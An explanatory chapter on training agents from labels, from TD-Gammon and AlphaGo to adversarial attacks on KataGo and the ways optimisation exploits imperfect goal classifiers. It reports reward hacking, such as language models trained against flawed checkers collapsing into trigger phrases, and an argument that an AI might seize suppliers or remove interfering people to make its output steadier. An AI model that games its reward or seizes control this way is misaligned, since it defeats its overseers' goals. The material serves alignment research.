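In *Connectionist Learning of Expert Preferences by Comparison Training*, Tesauro trained a network on an expert's choices of move instead of scores. He argued that scoring every alternative takes far too long, and that experts in many fields don't think in absolute scores anyway. It is more natural to let the expert play and to record which move they chose and which others they could have made. The network learns to compare two possible final positions, outputting 1 if the first is better and 0 if the second is.

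The training data came from 400 games, recorded without comments, in which Tesauro played both sides. Every move he passed over counted as worse than the one he played, so no one had to invent scores for the rest. But the record doesn't distinguish a move he nearly chose from one he would never have considered.

A network that compares pairs of positions could rank them inconsistently, with A above B, B above C, and C above A. Tesauro prevented this by building the network from two matching halves. Each half reduces one position to a single number, and the output depends on the difference between the two numbers, as in the Bradley-Terry model. Numbers always have a consistent order, so the rankings do too. Each half also gives an absolute score for a position, which experts find hard to write down and the network learned from choices alone.

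The comparison network had no hidden units and about 300 adjustable numbers, while the move-scoring network that Tesauro trained on the same games had 8,000. For most positions, the share of new examples on which the network chose Tesauro's move rose from 58 to 65 per cent. The win rate rose from 59 to 64 per cent against Gammontool, and from an estimated 35 to about 42 per cent against Tesauro himself.

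The blunders became rarer and milder, and Tesauro could now understand them. He describes the older networks more harshly here than in the 1989 paper, where their mistakes were "not at all random" and fell into clear categories. He now says that the old network made an atrocious blunder about once every two games, and that an alarming fraction of these had no logical explanation. He suggests that part of the improvement may come from removing the random scores, which had added several percentage points in the earlier experiment. Both can be true, because random labels are better than no labels for moves that the expert ignored, but worse than real ones.

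This work led to Neurogammon, a tournament program that learned from recorded expert games. It had hidden units and handled the doubling cube, which lets a player offer to double the stakes. According to *Neurogammon Wins Computer Olympiad* (Tesauro, 1989), it won all five of its matches at the first Computer Olympiad in London and became the first learning program to win any tournament. It played at a strong intermediate level, well below the best humans.

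### Learning from who won

Tesauro's next program, TD-Gammon, did without expert moves altogether. Its network estimated the probable outcome of a position, played both sides of a game by choosing the moves with the best estimates, and learned from the result. The method is *temporal-difference learning*, a form of the bootstrapping described earlier. Tesauro (1995), in *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon*, gives the rule for changing the network's weights w after move t:

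Δw = α (Yₜ₊₁ − Yₜ) × Σ λ^(t−k) ∇Yₖ

Y is the network's estimate, and α sets the size of the weight change. The sum runs over all positions k from the start of the game to t, and ∇Yₖ is the direction in which changing the weights raises the estimate for position k. At the end of the game, the actual result replaces Yₜ₊₁. The number λ, between 0 and 1, controls how strongly an unexpected change in the estimate late in the game affects the estimates for earlier positions.

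Suppose the network estimates White's chance of winning at 0.50, then 0.55, then 0.70, and White wins, which counts as 1. The successive differences are 0.05, 0.15 and 0.30. If λ is 1, the first position's correction includes all of them, for a total of 0.50, the gap between its estimate and the result. If λ is 0, it includes only the first difference, 0.05. If λ is 0.5, the later differences count for less, and the total is 0.05 + 0.075 + 0.075 = 0.20. So λ sets how much a position's label depends on the final result and how much on the network's estimate for the next position.

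Tesauro's backgammon network started with random weights and learned by playing against itself. Its early play was so aimless that games could last thousands of moves, but within a few thousand games it had learned to hit, play safe and build new points. After 200,000 games, a network with 40 hidden units, given only the raw board position, played about as well as Neurogammon, which used both expert examples and hand-made features. *Practical Issues in Temporal Difference Learning* (Tesauro, 1992) reports that such self-taught networks surpassed comparable ones trained on a massive set of expert examples.

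Tesauro then gave the self-taught networks the features he had designed for Neurogammon, and they played far better than every earlier program. In late 1991, the first version of the resulting program, TD-Gammon, lost 13 points over 51 games against three top players, or about a quarter of a point per game. Bill Robertie, a former world champion and one of the three, estimated that most commercial programs would lose well over a point per game against such opponents. The second version, which had more training and could look one move further ahead, lost 7 points over 38 games in 1992. Version 2.1 lost to Robertie by one point over 40 games. Tesauro (1994) rated it extremely close to the world's best players in *TD-Gammon, a Self-Teaching Backgammon Program, Achieves Master-Level Play*.

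The comparison with Neurogammon is about as fair as possible, since the two programs share a designer and features, but it doesn't show that a game's result is a better label than an expert's choice. A single result is a very poor label, because the dice may have decided the game. But results take no human effort to collect, and having 200,000 games instead of 400 makes up for a lot of noise. The later versions also searched further ahead.

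Experts were sometimes wrong, and collecting more of their labels would not have fixed this. For about 30 years, nearly all of them had played certain opening rolls by *slotting*, which means leaving a man exposed in the hope of securing a valuable location on the next turn. TD-Gammon instead split the two men at the back. Tesauro compared the two plays using *rollouts*, in which the program plays each candidate position to the end thousands of times with different dice, and splitting came out ahead. The rollouts were hardly an independent check, since the same program played them, but some top players tried splitting and won tournaments with it, and slotting nearly vanished from competition. A network trained on expert choices from the 1980s would have learned to slot, and any test against expert choices would have counted that as correct.

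TD-Gammon also played well even though its estimates were often wrong by a tenth of a point or more, which is larger than the difference between a master's move and an ordinary one. Tesauro explains that the positions a player chooses between on one turn are nearly identical, so the network misjudges them all by about the same amount and still ranks them correctly. In an example from the 1992 paper, two moves have true winning chances of 0.846 and 0.840. A network that estimates them at 0.842 and 0.843 picks the wrong move, while a much less accurate network that estimates 0.719 and 0.621 picks the right one. The errors cancel only when the positions are similar, so an agent that compares very different situations can't rely on this.

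### Many positions from one game

Go has about 250 legal moves in a typical position, and researchers long thought that learning a good scoring function for it was intractable. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes AlphaGo, a Google DeepMind program whose scoring function is a *value network* that predicts the winner from a board position. AlphaGo combined this network with search and with other networks that propose moves. It won 494 of 495 games against other Go programs and beat the European champion, Fan Hui, 5–0.

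DeepMind first tried to train the value network using a collection of 29.4 million positions from 160,000 games between strong human players on an online Go server. Each position was labelled +1 if the player to move went on to win and −1 if not, and the network was trained by regression to predict this label. The average squared error was 0.19 on the training positions and 0.37 on positions from games outside the training set. Silver and colleagues concluded that the network had memorised the outcomes of particular games instead of learning to judge positions.

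Successive positions in a Go game differ by one stone, and all of them carry the same result. The collection has 29.4 million positions but only 160,000 separate results, or about 184 positions per result. If Black leads for 200 moves and then loses through an oversight, all of those good positions are labelled as losses for Black, with the sign changing according to whose turn it is. A network can fit these labels by recognising an unusual arrangement of stones in one corner, which stays on the board for most of the game, and associating it with a loss for Black. This lowers the training error but doesn't help the network judge positions from other games. If the positions came from 200 different games, a few oversights would average out, and the network couldn't predict all the results from a single corner.

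The remedy was to take one position from each game, so Silver and colleagues had AlphaGo's move-choosing networks play 30 million games. In each game, a network trained to imitate human moves played up to a randomly chosen point. The program then made one random legal move, and a stronger network, improved through self-play, finished the game for both sides. The data set included only the position just after the random move, together with the game's result. The random move and the imitation of human play made the positions more varied.

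| Training data for the value network | Error on training data | Error on new data |
|---|---|---|
| All positions from human games | 0.19 | 0.37 |
| One position from each of 30 million self-play games | 0.226 | 0.234 |

The gap between training and test error shrank from 0.18 to 0.008. This is much better evidence of reduced overfitting than the fall in test error from 0.37 to 0.234, because the second test used positions from self-play, whose results may be easier to predict than those of games between people. Even a small average error can hide positions that the network misjudges badly, and attacks on later Go programs found such positions.

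AlphaGo's value network learned to evaluate positions from the results of games, which the rules decide, although its success is sometimes taken as proof that a machine can learn to evaluate situations from human judgements. It learned how often AlphaGo's stronger self-play network would win from a position. Silver and colleagues found that this worked better in the full program than a value function based on the network that imitated people. Human choices did help the program search for moves. The imitation network suggested moves to the search better than the self-play network did, despite being a weaker player, presumably because people consider a wider range of promising moves.

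Strong engines since AlphaGo have mostly taken their labels from computer play as well. KataGo in Go and Leela Chess Zero in chess learn from the results of games against themselves. The developers of Stockfish, another leading chess engine, have trained its scoring network on data from Leela, including Leela's evaluations of positions, which serve as labels. Computer-generated labels are older than any of these programs. Tesauro and Sejnowski mention an Othello project from the 1980s that fitted a scoring function to exact values, which a computer had found by searching late positions to the end of the game.

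## Why board games suit the method, and where they still go wrong

The labels behind these programs were often poor. Tesauro left most backgammon moves unscored, and one oversight can decide a game of Go that the loser otherwise played well. The programs learned to play well anyway, partly because board games meet six conditions that few other tasks meet together:

1. The model sees the whole state. If a good state and a bad one look identical to the model, it gives them the same score, and more labels won't help. In chess, nothing that matters is hidden.
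2. The labeller can judge the state from what she sees. Anyone can see three crosses in a row. In other tasks, Van Roy notes, people may be judging a situation as they picture it in their heads, and the learner then has to work out what they are picturing as well as how much they like it.
3. The encoding, meaning the symbols or numbers that represent a state inside the program, stays fixed. Otherwise the labels may stop referring to anything, as Soares warned. A point on a Go board will always be empty, black or white.
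4. The labels cover the states that the agent will seek. Otherwise the agent may head straight for states whose scores are guesses. A program that plays against itself keeps recording results for the positions it currently reaches.
5. People can check success without the model. The rules of chess determine who won, whatever score a network gives the final position.
6. The agent can't tamper with the board, the encoding or the labels. If it could, that might be an easier way to a high score than achieving the goal. A chess program's only actions are legal moves, and none of them edits the record of the game.

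### Noughts and crosses

Noughts and crosses easily meets five of these conditions, but whether the labels cover enough depends on which boards people label. X moves first, and the game ends when one player has three marks in a row or all nine squares are full. Developers who want to teach an agent what counts as a win for X might well label only finished games, since a game has no winner until it ends.

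The UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Tic-Tac-Toe Endgame* (1991), a data set for testing learning programs, contains all 958 possible finished boards, each labelled by whether X won. X wins on 626 of them, O wins on 316, and 16 are draws.

A goal classifier could fit these labels almost perfectly by learning the false rule that X has won whenever the number of marks is odd. X makes the odd-numbered marks, so the total is odd when X completes a row and even when O does. The rule fails only on the 16 draws, which have nine marks and no winner, so it is right on 942 of the 958 boards, or 98.3 per cent.

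A network could easily learn this rule by adding 1 for each cross and subtracting 1 for each nought, which gives 1 after X's move and 0 after O's. Even a network without hidden units can do that, whereas recognising three in a row requires combining information from several squares. A learning method biased towards simple functions might therefore learn the false rule.

Testing the classifier on boards kept out of the training data would not reveal the problem, because those are finished games too. *Tic-Tac-Toe Endgame database* (Aha, 1991) lists the test results of six early learning programs on this data, from 82.0 to 99.1 per cent, and the false rule would have scored higher than five of them.

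An agent that uses the classifier as its goal can achieve it by putting a cross anywhere on the empty board. One is an odd number of marks, so the classifier labels the board a win for X. All nine opening moves achieve the goal equally well, so the agent has no reason to make three in a row.

The developers could try to fix this by consulting the classifier only when a game is over. It would then be wrong only on draws, which make up 1.7 per cent of finished boards. But noughts and crosses always ends in a draw if neither player makes a mistake. Lomont (2024), in *Minimal Size Tic Tac Toe Trees*, had a perfect program play itself 100,000 times, and every game was a draw. Against an opponent that good, the classifier would record every draw as a win for X. Its accuracy of 98.3 per cent gives each finished board equal weight, but games between good players keep ending on the same 16 drawn boards.

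A better remedy is to label the unfinished boards as well. Each square is empty, a cross or a nought, so there can't be more than 3⁹ = 19,683 boards, and *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook, explains that this overestimates the number that can occur in a game. Lomont counted the reachable boards with a program that tried every move from every position and skipped boards it had already seen. It found 5,478. *Multiway Game 02*, a notebook of computer calculations, counts the boards on which nobody has won:

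| Marks on the board | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boards without a winner | 1 | 9 | 72 | 252 | 756 | 1,140 | 1,372 | 696 | 222 | 16 |
| The false rule is | right | wrong | right | wrong | right | wrong | right | wrong | right | wrong |

These add up to 4,536. The other 942 boards have a winner, matching the data set's 626 wins for X and 316 for O. The false rule misclassifies the 2,113 boards in the odd-numbered columns and gets the remaining 3,365 right, so its accuracy falls to 61.4 per cent. A classifier that always output "X has not won" would get 88.6 per cent.

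The developers could have caught this mistake with far fewer labels. Nearly half of the unfinished boards have an odd number of marks, so labels for five of them, picked at random, would contradict the rule about 96 per cent of the time. But the developers would first have to realise that unfinished boards were missing. If they label everything, they don't have to foresee what the model will get wrong, and they don't need it to generalise.

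Labelling every board is feasible here, and Lomont found that only 765 remain if rotated and mirrored copies count as one. But this is possible only in a small, closed domain. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) cites an estimate of about 10^172 possible states for Go. A billion labels a second since the Big Bang would have covered fewer than 10^27 of them. A kitchen doesn't even have a fixed list of states, since somebody can always bring home a new kind of object.

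### A wrong value estimate and a wrong goal

Most positions in Go and chess will never have a label, but the rules still define the goal exactly, and a program can apply them to any finished game. Programs such as KataGo learn the value function. If KataGo's network overrates a position, KataGo may steer towards it and lose. During training, that result becomes a label that lowers the estimate, and after training, people can still count the lost games.

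An agent with a learned goal lacks this check. If the goal classifier overrates a state, the agent steers towards that state, and when it gets there the classifier labels it a success. The more often this happens, the better the agent's record looks. Developers will discover the mistake only if someone looks at what the agent has done or measures success another way.

Van Roy describes an experiment by Christiano and colleagues in which an agent playing the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* had to climb a ladder on the way to a key, but stopped at the top of the ladder. Van Roy's explanation is that the reward model confused reward with value, because people prefer clips in which the agent gets closer to the key. The agent was doing well by the learned reward, but the game's own score gave the researchers an independent way to see that it was not playing well.

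Van Roy also constructs an example in which the learned score and the true reward diverge completely. An agent has to pass through an intermediate state, with a reward of −1, to reach a goal with a reward of 20. It then spends a long time in a neutral state before it can try again. If the round trip takes 100 steps, going for the goal earns an average reward of (20 − 1)/100 = 0.19 per step.

Suppose the reward model wrongly gives the intermediate state a reward of 1 because that state leads to the goal. Going for the goal now scores 0.21 per step, but staying in the intermediate state scores 1, so the agent stays there. Its true average reward is −1, the lowest any policy can get, yet its training score is nearly five times that of an agent that goes for the goal. Van Roy cites a proof that even slight confusion of this kind leads to the worst possible policy if the goal is valuable enough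 and the agent can reach it only rarely.

An exact win condition also lets researchers search for a program's mistakes automatically. They can train a second program to play against the first and reward the second for winning. If the only measure of success were the first program's own estimates, the second program would have no reliable reward to learn from.

### Beating KataGo without playing well

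Wang and colleagues searched in this way for mistakes made by KataGo, which was then the strongest publicly available Go program and far better than any human. In Go, players take turns placing stones on a grid, and a player captures a group of the opponent's stones by filling every empty point next to it. The player who controls more of the board at the end wins.

The attacking program could only place stones or pass, like any other player. During its own search it could run KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies, but it had no access to the numbers inside the network. It began with random weights and played against a fixed copy of KataGo, learning only from its own moves. At first it would have lost every game against the full program, so Wang and colleagues started it against an early, weaker version. As its win rate rose, they moved on to later versions and then let KataGo search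 more.

The first attacker won 99.9 per cent of its games against KataGo playing without search, after training with 0.13 per cent of the computing used to train KataGo. It secured one corner and left stray stones in the much larger area KataGo controlled. KataGo then passed, the attacker passed too, and the game ended. Under the scoring rules KataGo's developers had trained it on, an area doesn't count for a player while enemy stones remain in it, so the attacker won.

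Two people would normally agree that the stray stones were dead and take them off the board, so KataGo may not really have been outplayed. The rules defined winning exactly, but their definition differed from that of most players. Wang and colleagues then stopped KataGo from passing while a pass could still affect the result, and the attacker lost all 1,000 games.

A second attacker, trained against the corrected program, exposed a mistake about Go itself. The attacker gets KataGo to build a large ring-shaped group of stones, then surrounds the ring and captures it. KataGo typically puts its chance of winning above 99 per cent for most of the game, and the estimate often collapses only one move before the capture. If success had been defined by that estimate, these positions would have been false positives, and KataGo's record would have looked excellent.

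More search helps KataGo, but not enough to stop the attacker from winning most games. Researchers measure search in *visits*, roughly the number of times the program extends its search before it moves. At 4,096 visits per move, which Wang and colleagues estimate makes KataGo much stronger than the best humans, the attacker won 97.3 per cent of 1,000 games. At 10 million visits, which can take more than an hour per move on good home hardware, it still won 72 per cent of 50 games.

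The attacker loses to human amateurs. But one of the researchers, a Go expert, learned its strategy by studying its games and beat a top-ranked KataGo bot more than 90 per cent of the time. He could win even after giving the bot nine free stones. A human professional given that handicap would beat practically anyone.

KataGo isn't the only program with this weakness. Without any training against them, the attacker won 6.1 per cent of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5 per cent against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. Even these low rates are remarkable for such a weak player, and people have since used the ring strategy to beat both programs. Wang and colleagues also cite another group, which trained an attacker against a copy of AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo. That attacker won 65 per cent of games when the copy searched with 800 visits.

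The coverage condition failed. Self-play labels every game correctly, but it covers only the positions that come up when a program plays itself, and these ring-shaped groups evidently came up too rarely for the program to learn to judge them. They must be rare in ordinary play as well, because enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since 2019, and Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited the weakness before them.

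### Three defences

KataGo's developers tried to fix this by adding the missing positions to its training. From December 2022, they started 0.08 per cent of its self-play games from positions in which the ring attack was already under way. By May 2023, the original attacker lost all 50 games against a version that used only 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker against the improved KataGo. The retrained attacker used a slightly different ring and won 47 per cent of 400 games against KataGo at 4,096 visits.

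Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested this defence again, along with two others, in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* They expected Go to be a good setting for building a program without such weaknesses, because Go programs already play far better than people, an opponent can do little except place a stone, and a novice can easily learn to defend against the ring attack.

They first attacked KataGo versions from December 2023 and May 2024, which had more than twice as much training on ring positions as the May 2023 version. For the second defence, they alternated between improving KataGo and improving the attacker for nine rounds. In each round, KataGo played 18 per cent of its games against the latest attacker and the rest against itself, until its win rate stopped rising. The attacker then trained against the new version.

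In the third defence, Tseng and colleagues replaced KataGo's *convolutional network* with a *vision transformer*. A convolutional network combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board, and KataGo's developer had suggested that such a network might learn a local way of judging whether a group is safe, which then fails on large groups. A vision transformer can relate distant parts of the board directly. Tseng and colleagues trained theirs from scratch through self-play and estimated that it reached the level of the top human players at 32,768 visits.

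All three held up fairly well against the old attackers, and none of them withstood newly trained ones:

| Defence | New attack | Defender's visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added positions, December 2023 | ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| Added positions, December 2023 | "gift" | 512 | 91% |
| Added positions, May 2024 | ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds | ring, from the last attacker in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
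| Nine rounds | ring, from a separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
| Vision transformer | ring | 65,536 | 78% |

The "gift" attack was new. KataGo needlessly gives up two stones, apparently because it evaluates the position as if it could capture one back. The rules forbid that capture because it would repeat an earlier position, and without it a dead group of the attacker's stones comes back to life. KataGo makes this mistake even though its network has an input that marks the moves this rule forbids.

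The defences did make attacks harder. The separately trained attacker that won 81 per cent of its games at 512 visits won only 4 per cent at 4,096. *Beyond the Board*, a summary by FAR.AI, the non-profit institute behind much of this work, reports that the ring attack's win rate against the December 2023 version fell from 65 to 27 per cent when KataGo used 65,536 visits. Still, Tseng and colleagues estimate that superhuman play starts at 64 visits, so all the KataGo versions in the table were superhuman when they lost to these attackers.

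The nine rounds gave the most discouraging result for anyone who hopes to fix a model by labelling its mistakes. With enough search, each version of KataGo learned to beat the attackers it had already met, but each new attacker found another ring. The rings differed in size, position and the stones inside them. To people these differences are subtle and the defence is about equally easy in every case, but KataGo's learning from one kind of ring carried over poorly to the next. In a comment on *Beyond the Board*, KataGo's developer cautions against reading much into which variant a particular attacker finds, since most are ring attacks of some kind. That makes it more striking that KataGo didn't learn the general idea after training on repeated examples of it.

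Tseng and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks are not the cause, and suspect self-play. A program whose only opponent shares its strength and blind spots may never face play that exposes errors in how it judges a group. Self-play is a plausible cause, but the evidence for ruling out convolutional networks comes from one 16-layer transformer, and they allow that a much deeper one might do better. They also think that training against a large enough collection of attacks might work. The main obstacle is finding the attacks, which took 18 times as much computing in the nine rounds as defending against them.

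Later work has looked for ways to find failures with less computation. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) presents MADRID, which searches for varied situations in which an agent does badly, without training an attacker for each agent. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) tests models that predict the next move in a game. An opponent plays the legal move most likely to make the model respond with an illegal one. Here again, a program can use the rules to check with certainty whether a move is legal.

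KataGo rarely reached the positions it misjudged until an opponent steered it there. An agent that maximises a learned goal can reach such states on its own.

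## How optimisation exploits an imperfect goal classifier

Suppose an agent can reach a million states, of which 100 are good. A goal classifier accepts 95 of the good states and wrongly accepts 0.1 per cent of the bad ones, or about 1,000. The classifier labels about 99.9 per cent of all states correctly, but only about 9 per cent of the roughly 1,095 states it accepts are good.

Developers who test the classifier on randomly chosen states will find that it is highly accurate, mainly because good states are rare. A classifier that rejected every state would be right 99.99 per cent of the time. The agent, however, looks only for states that the classifier accepts, and 91 per cent of those are bad. If it goes to the first one it finds, it will probably end up in a bad state. For nine in ten accepted states to be good, the developers would have to cut the number of bad states the classifier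 accepts from 1,000 to about 10.

An agent that seeks the highest score may have a better or worse chance of reaching a good state than 9 per cent. Suppose the scores of the good and bad states each follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the bad states average 0. To produce the error rates above, the good states must average about 4.7. The best of the 100 good states will then usually score around 7, and the best of the bad ones just under 5. A more thorough search helps here, because the highest-scoring state is almost certainly good. But if one bad state scores 12, the agent will choose it, even though the classifier's accuracy changes by at most one state in a million, which no ordinary test would detect.

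Singh and colleagues warn that a policy trained against a fixed classifier can reach states that are unlike any in the training data and that the classifier misclassifies as successful. They argue that ruling this out in advance would require negative examples covering the entire state space.

### What a low error rate guarantees

Low error on the training data does not guarantee good behaviour. Suppose the target error rate is 0.01 per cent, and a bad state that the agent can reach makes up less than 0.01 per cent of the data. A classifier could meet the target by being right about every other state, yet give this one its highest score. An agent that maximises the score would then go to the bad state. The same argument works for any target above zero, provided that some reachable bad state is rare enough in the data and nothing stops the agent from going there. If every reachable state made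 up at least 0.01 per cent of the data, an error rate below that would rule out mistakes on those states, but there could be at most 10,000 of them.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) defines a *reward-model generalisation gap* as the difference between how well a reward model predicts preferences on data like its training data and on the optimised policy's outputs. It treats Goodhart's law, the maxim that a measure stops being reliable once people aim for it, as a useful warning but not a theorem about every reward model. The warning would be wrong for the bell curves above.

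Even a perfect fit to the labels can lead to the worst possible behaviour. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) proves this for a small example like Van Roy's, in which an agent has to pass through a state with a reward of −1 to reach a valuable goal. The theorem assumes that people judge states by their value instead of their reward, that the data compare single moves and connect all the states, and that the learned reward minimises the training loss exactly. It also requires the goal's reward, M, to exceed (1 + ε + ε²)/(1 − ε²), where ε is another parameter of the example, between 0 and 1. This bound isn't demanding, as it is about 1.12 when ε is 0.1. Under these conditions, every policy that maximises the learned reward earns a true average reward of −1. The theorem covers only this constructed example, so it doesn't show how often real tasks resemble it.

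Higher accuracy also doesn't guarantee that a policy improves faster. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that, for almost any two levels of accuracy, there are two reward models for language models with those accuracies where the more accurate one trains the policy much more slowly. In one case, the slow model ranks every pair of outputs correctly, while the fast one is right only when it compares one particular output with a worse one. The slow model gives nearly equal scores to the policy's initial outputs, so the policy has little to learn from. The proof uses an idealised policy and shows only that such models exist.

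### Variables that the objective leaves out

Some false positives arise because the objective lacks information about something people care about. Soares quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell's warning that a system optimising a function of many variables, when its objective depends on only a few of them, "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". Soares compares this to linear programming, where the objective is a weighted sum and the limits on the variables are straight lines or flat surfaces. The highest score then lies at a corner of the permitted region, or along an edge that includes its corners. He expects the best solutions to other goals to lie at the boundary for similar reasons, but this is only an intuition.

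He also cites an experiment by Bird and Layzell, in which an evolutionary algorithm had to design a circuit that produced an oscillating signal. The algorithm turned the tracks on its circuit board into a makeshift radio and amplified signals from nearby machines. The researchers' description of a circuit board had no variable for radio reception, so they could not have ruled this out by examining the designs that description allowed.

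*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) formalises the argument as a theorem. In its model, a person values several attributes of the world, but the agent's objective includes only some of them. Limited resources force the agent to trade one attribute against another. If the agent settles on a final state, every omitted attribute must be at its minimum. Otherwise the agent could still lower an omitted attribute slightly and use the freed resources to raise an included one, so it would not have settled.

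Their example is a website that recommends content. People value advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community, and the total value is the sum of the four. The squares of the four amounts can't add up to more than 100. The designers include only revenue and quality in the objective. Revenue is easy to measure, quality and diversity are costly to measure, and well-being is extremely hard to measure. With a starting point chosen for illustration, the calculation runs as follows:

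| | Revenue | Quality | Diversity | Well-being | Objective | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3 | 3 | 6.4 | 6.4 | 6 | 18.8 |
| Partway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

At first the objective and the total value rise together, so the designers have good reason to think the objective works. After the middle row, the objective keeps rising while the total value falls below its starting level.

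Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell point out that a minimum in the theorem need not be bad, because an attribute may be unable to fall below a comfortable level. To prove that the total value becomes arbitrarily low, they need two more conditions. At least one unmentioned attribute must be able to fall far enough, and any large enough change to the world must be either impossible or undesirable. Steadily diminishing returns from each attribute can satisfy the second condition. They also assume that more of a mentioned attribute always raises the objective, and that the agent eventually maximises the objective.

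A goal classifier does not fit that assumption well. Its output can't exceed 1, so a robot whose table already scores 0.999 has almost nothing to gain from a tidier table. *dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation*, a post on the Alignment Forum, argues that modest targets can be dangerous too. Suppose an AI has to produce 15 widgets, and its utility is −(v − 15)², where v is the number produced. Random events make v vary, so its expected utility is

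−var(v) − (E(v) − 15)²

The second term is zero if production averages 15. The AI can still improve the first term by making production unusually steady, for instance by building spare capacity, taking control of its suppliers or removing people who might interfere. Similarly, a robot that gets a reward for every moment the table is tidy could get more reward by keeping people out of the kitchen.

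This shows that the incentive exists but not how strong it is. If the variance is already 1, the AI can gain at most 1 unit of utility by removing it, and even a small loss of utility from seizing suppliers would outweigh that gain.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose two remedies. The agent could leave attributes missing from the objective unchanged, but this requires a way to identify or protect them. Or people could revise the objective as the world changes, so that it always includes what matters most at the time. They prove that such revisions keep improving the outcome up to a point, if the agent wastes nothing and changes the world slowly compared with the pace of revisions.

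### Which false positives get exploited

Agents exploit some false positives much more than others, a difference the opening example leaves out. In *Checking the Checkers*, Gupta and Joshi (2026) reviewed 58 studies of errors in the automatic checkers used to reward language models. These checkers may compare an answer with a key, run a program against tests or use another language model as a judge. Gupta and Joshi found that the harm an error does depends less on how often it occurs than on whether the model being trained can find and reproduce it.

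Suppose the classifier in the opening example made its errors at random on each visit. It would accept a bad state on 0.1% of visits and a good state on 95%, so the agent would get 950 times as much reward by staying in a good state. If the classifier instead makes the same errors every time, each of the 1,000 misjudged bad states gives the agent as much reward as a real success on every visit.

For random errors, Gupta and Joshi describe a theory in which the speed of learning is proportional to

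J = 1 − (false positive rate) − (false negative rate)

The opening classifier has a J of 1 − 0.001 − 0.05 = 0.949, so learning would hardly slow down. When J is 0, the reward carries no information, and when J is below 0, the policy learns the wrong thing. In an experiment by Lv and colleagues, the language model Qwen2.5-7B rose from 5 to 72 per cent on a mathematics test with the rewards reversed for 40 per cent of the questions, compared with 76 per cent when all rewards were correct. With 50 per cent reversed, where J is 0, it learned nothing. The theory is incomplete, because Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with only 30 per cent reversed, where J is still 0.4.

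Errors are far more damaging when the policy can trigger them reliably. Egashira and colleagues planted false positives in the checker for a set of arithmetic tasks. When "python" triggered them, the share of correct answers ended at 0.6 per cent, compared with 85.6 per cent for a clean checker. When the opening word "Certainly" triggered them, the share levelled off at 64.3 per cent. A trigger that worked only half the time did no such damage, because it gave too small an advantage. The loss depended on the extra reward a trigger brought, multiplied by how often the model produced it before training.

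Checkers with natural flaws show the same pattern. One language-model judge tended to accept phrases that usually introduce an explanation. After a model was trained against it, 94 per cent of the model's outputs were "Thought Process:". With another judge, 5 of 10 training runs on mathematics collapsed, mostly into empty answers. By contrast, tests that accepted some wrong programs raised the training reward by about 8 points without affecting accuracy on new problems. The policy had apparently found no way to produce more of the wrong programs that passed.

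Error rates measured before training may not hold during it. One checker without an answer key rejected 68 per cent of a weak model's wrong answers but only 17 per cent of a strong model's. When a policy was trained on a medical task with a weak judge, the share of newly credited criteria that its answers didn't really meet grew from 39 to 65 per cent.

This is indirect evidence about goal classifiers. The review mostly leaves out reward models learned from human preferences, and 44 of the 46 studies that trained a policy used a Qwen model. A robot also has to cause a false positive physically, which is harder than writing the word "Certainly". But the explanation doesn't depend on language. A policy can learn to repeat an error only if it reaches the error and is rewarded for it.

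### Retraining on the states the agent visits

Any fix for a faulty reward has to assume something about which states have correct rewards. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) proves that without such an assumption, every agent can do badly. In one example, a robot receives a high reward for standing in the shower. It could bake cakes instead in case that reward is an error, but the reward for baking cakes may be the false one.

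*Variational inverse control with events*, or VICE, is the main repair. It relies on the user's success examples and treats everything the agent does as a failure. Fu and colleagues describe the following procedure:

1. The user supplies success examples, but no negative examples.
2. The agent acts according to its current policy and records the states it visits.
3. The training program updates the classifier to distinguish the success examples, labelled 1, from the visited states, labelled 0.
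4. Reinforcement learning adjusts the policy towards states that the updated classifier scores highly.
5. The program returns to step 2 and repeats the process.

Suppose a robot discovers that throwing a white cloth over the clutter on a table earns a high score. As it repeats this, more pictures of covered clutter enter the negative examples, so the score for covered clutter falls and the robot has to try something else.

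The original version also accounts for actions. Its classifier is D = p/(p + π), where p is learned and π is the probability that the policy chooses the action. The reward is log D − log(1 − D), which simplifies to log p − log π. Including π corrects for how often the policy takes each action, so that p can come to represent the probability of success. This classifier would require users to supply an action with every success example, which is awkward if they only have photographs. Singh and colleagues instead draw the missing actions from the current policy.

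A simpler version classifies states alone, with equal numbers of success examples and visited states in each training batch. Write q for the share of success examples that consist of a given state, and v for its share of the visited states. With D for the classifier's output, that state contributes

−½[q log D + v log(1 − D)]

to the average cross-entropy loss. The loss is lowest where its derivative is zero, which means that q/D = v/(1 − D). The best possible output is therefore

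D = q/(q + v)

The formula shows that a successful state keeps a score of at least 0.5 only if its share of the agent's visits is no larger than its share of the examples, even though half of every batch consists of successes.

| State | q | v | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The only success state, where the agent always is | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| One of ten equally common success states, all visited equally | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
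| One of the ten, where the agent always is | 0.1 | 1 | 0.09 |
| A real success missing from the examples | 0 | above 0 | 0 |
| A false positive that the agent visits | 0 | above 0 | 0 |

The claim also depends on balanced batches. With nine visited states for every success example, the score in the first row would be 1/(1 + 9), or 0.1.

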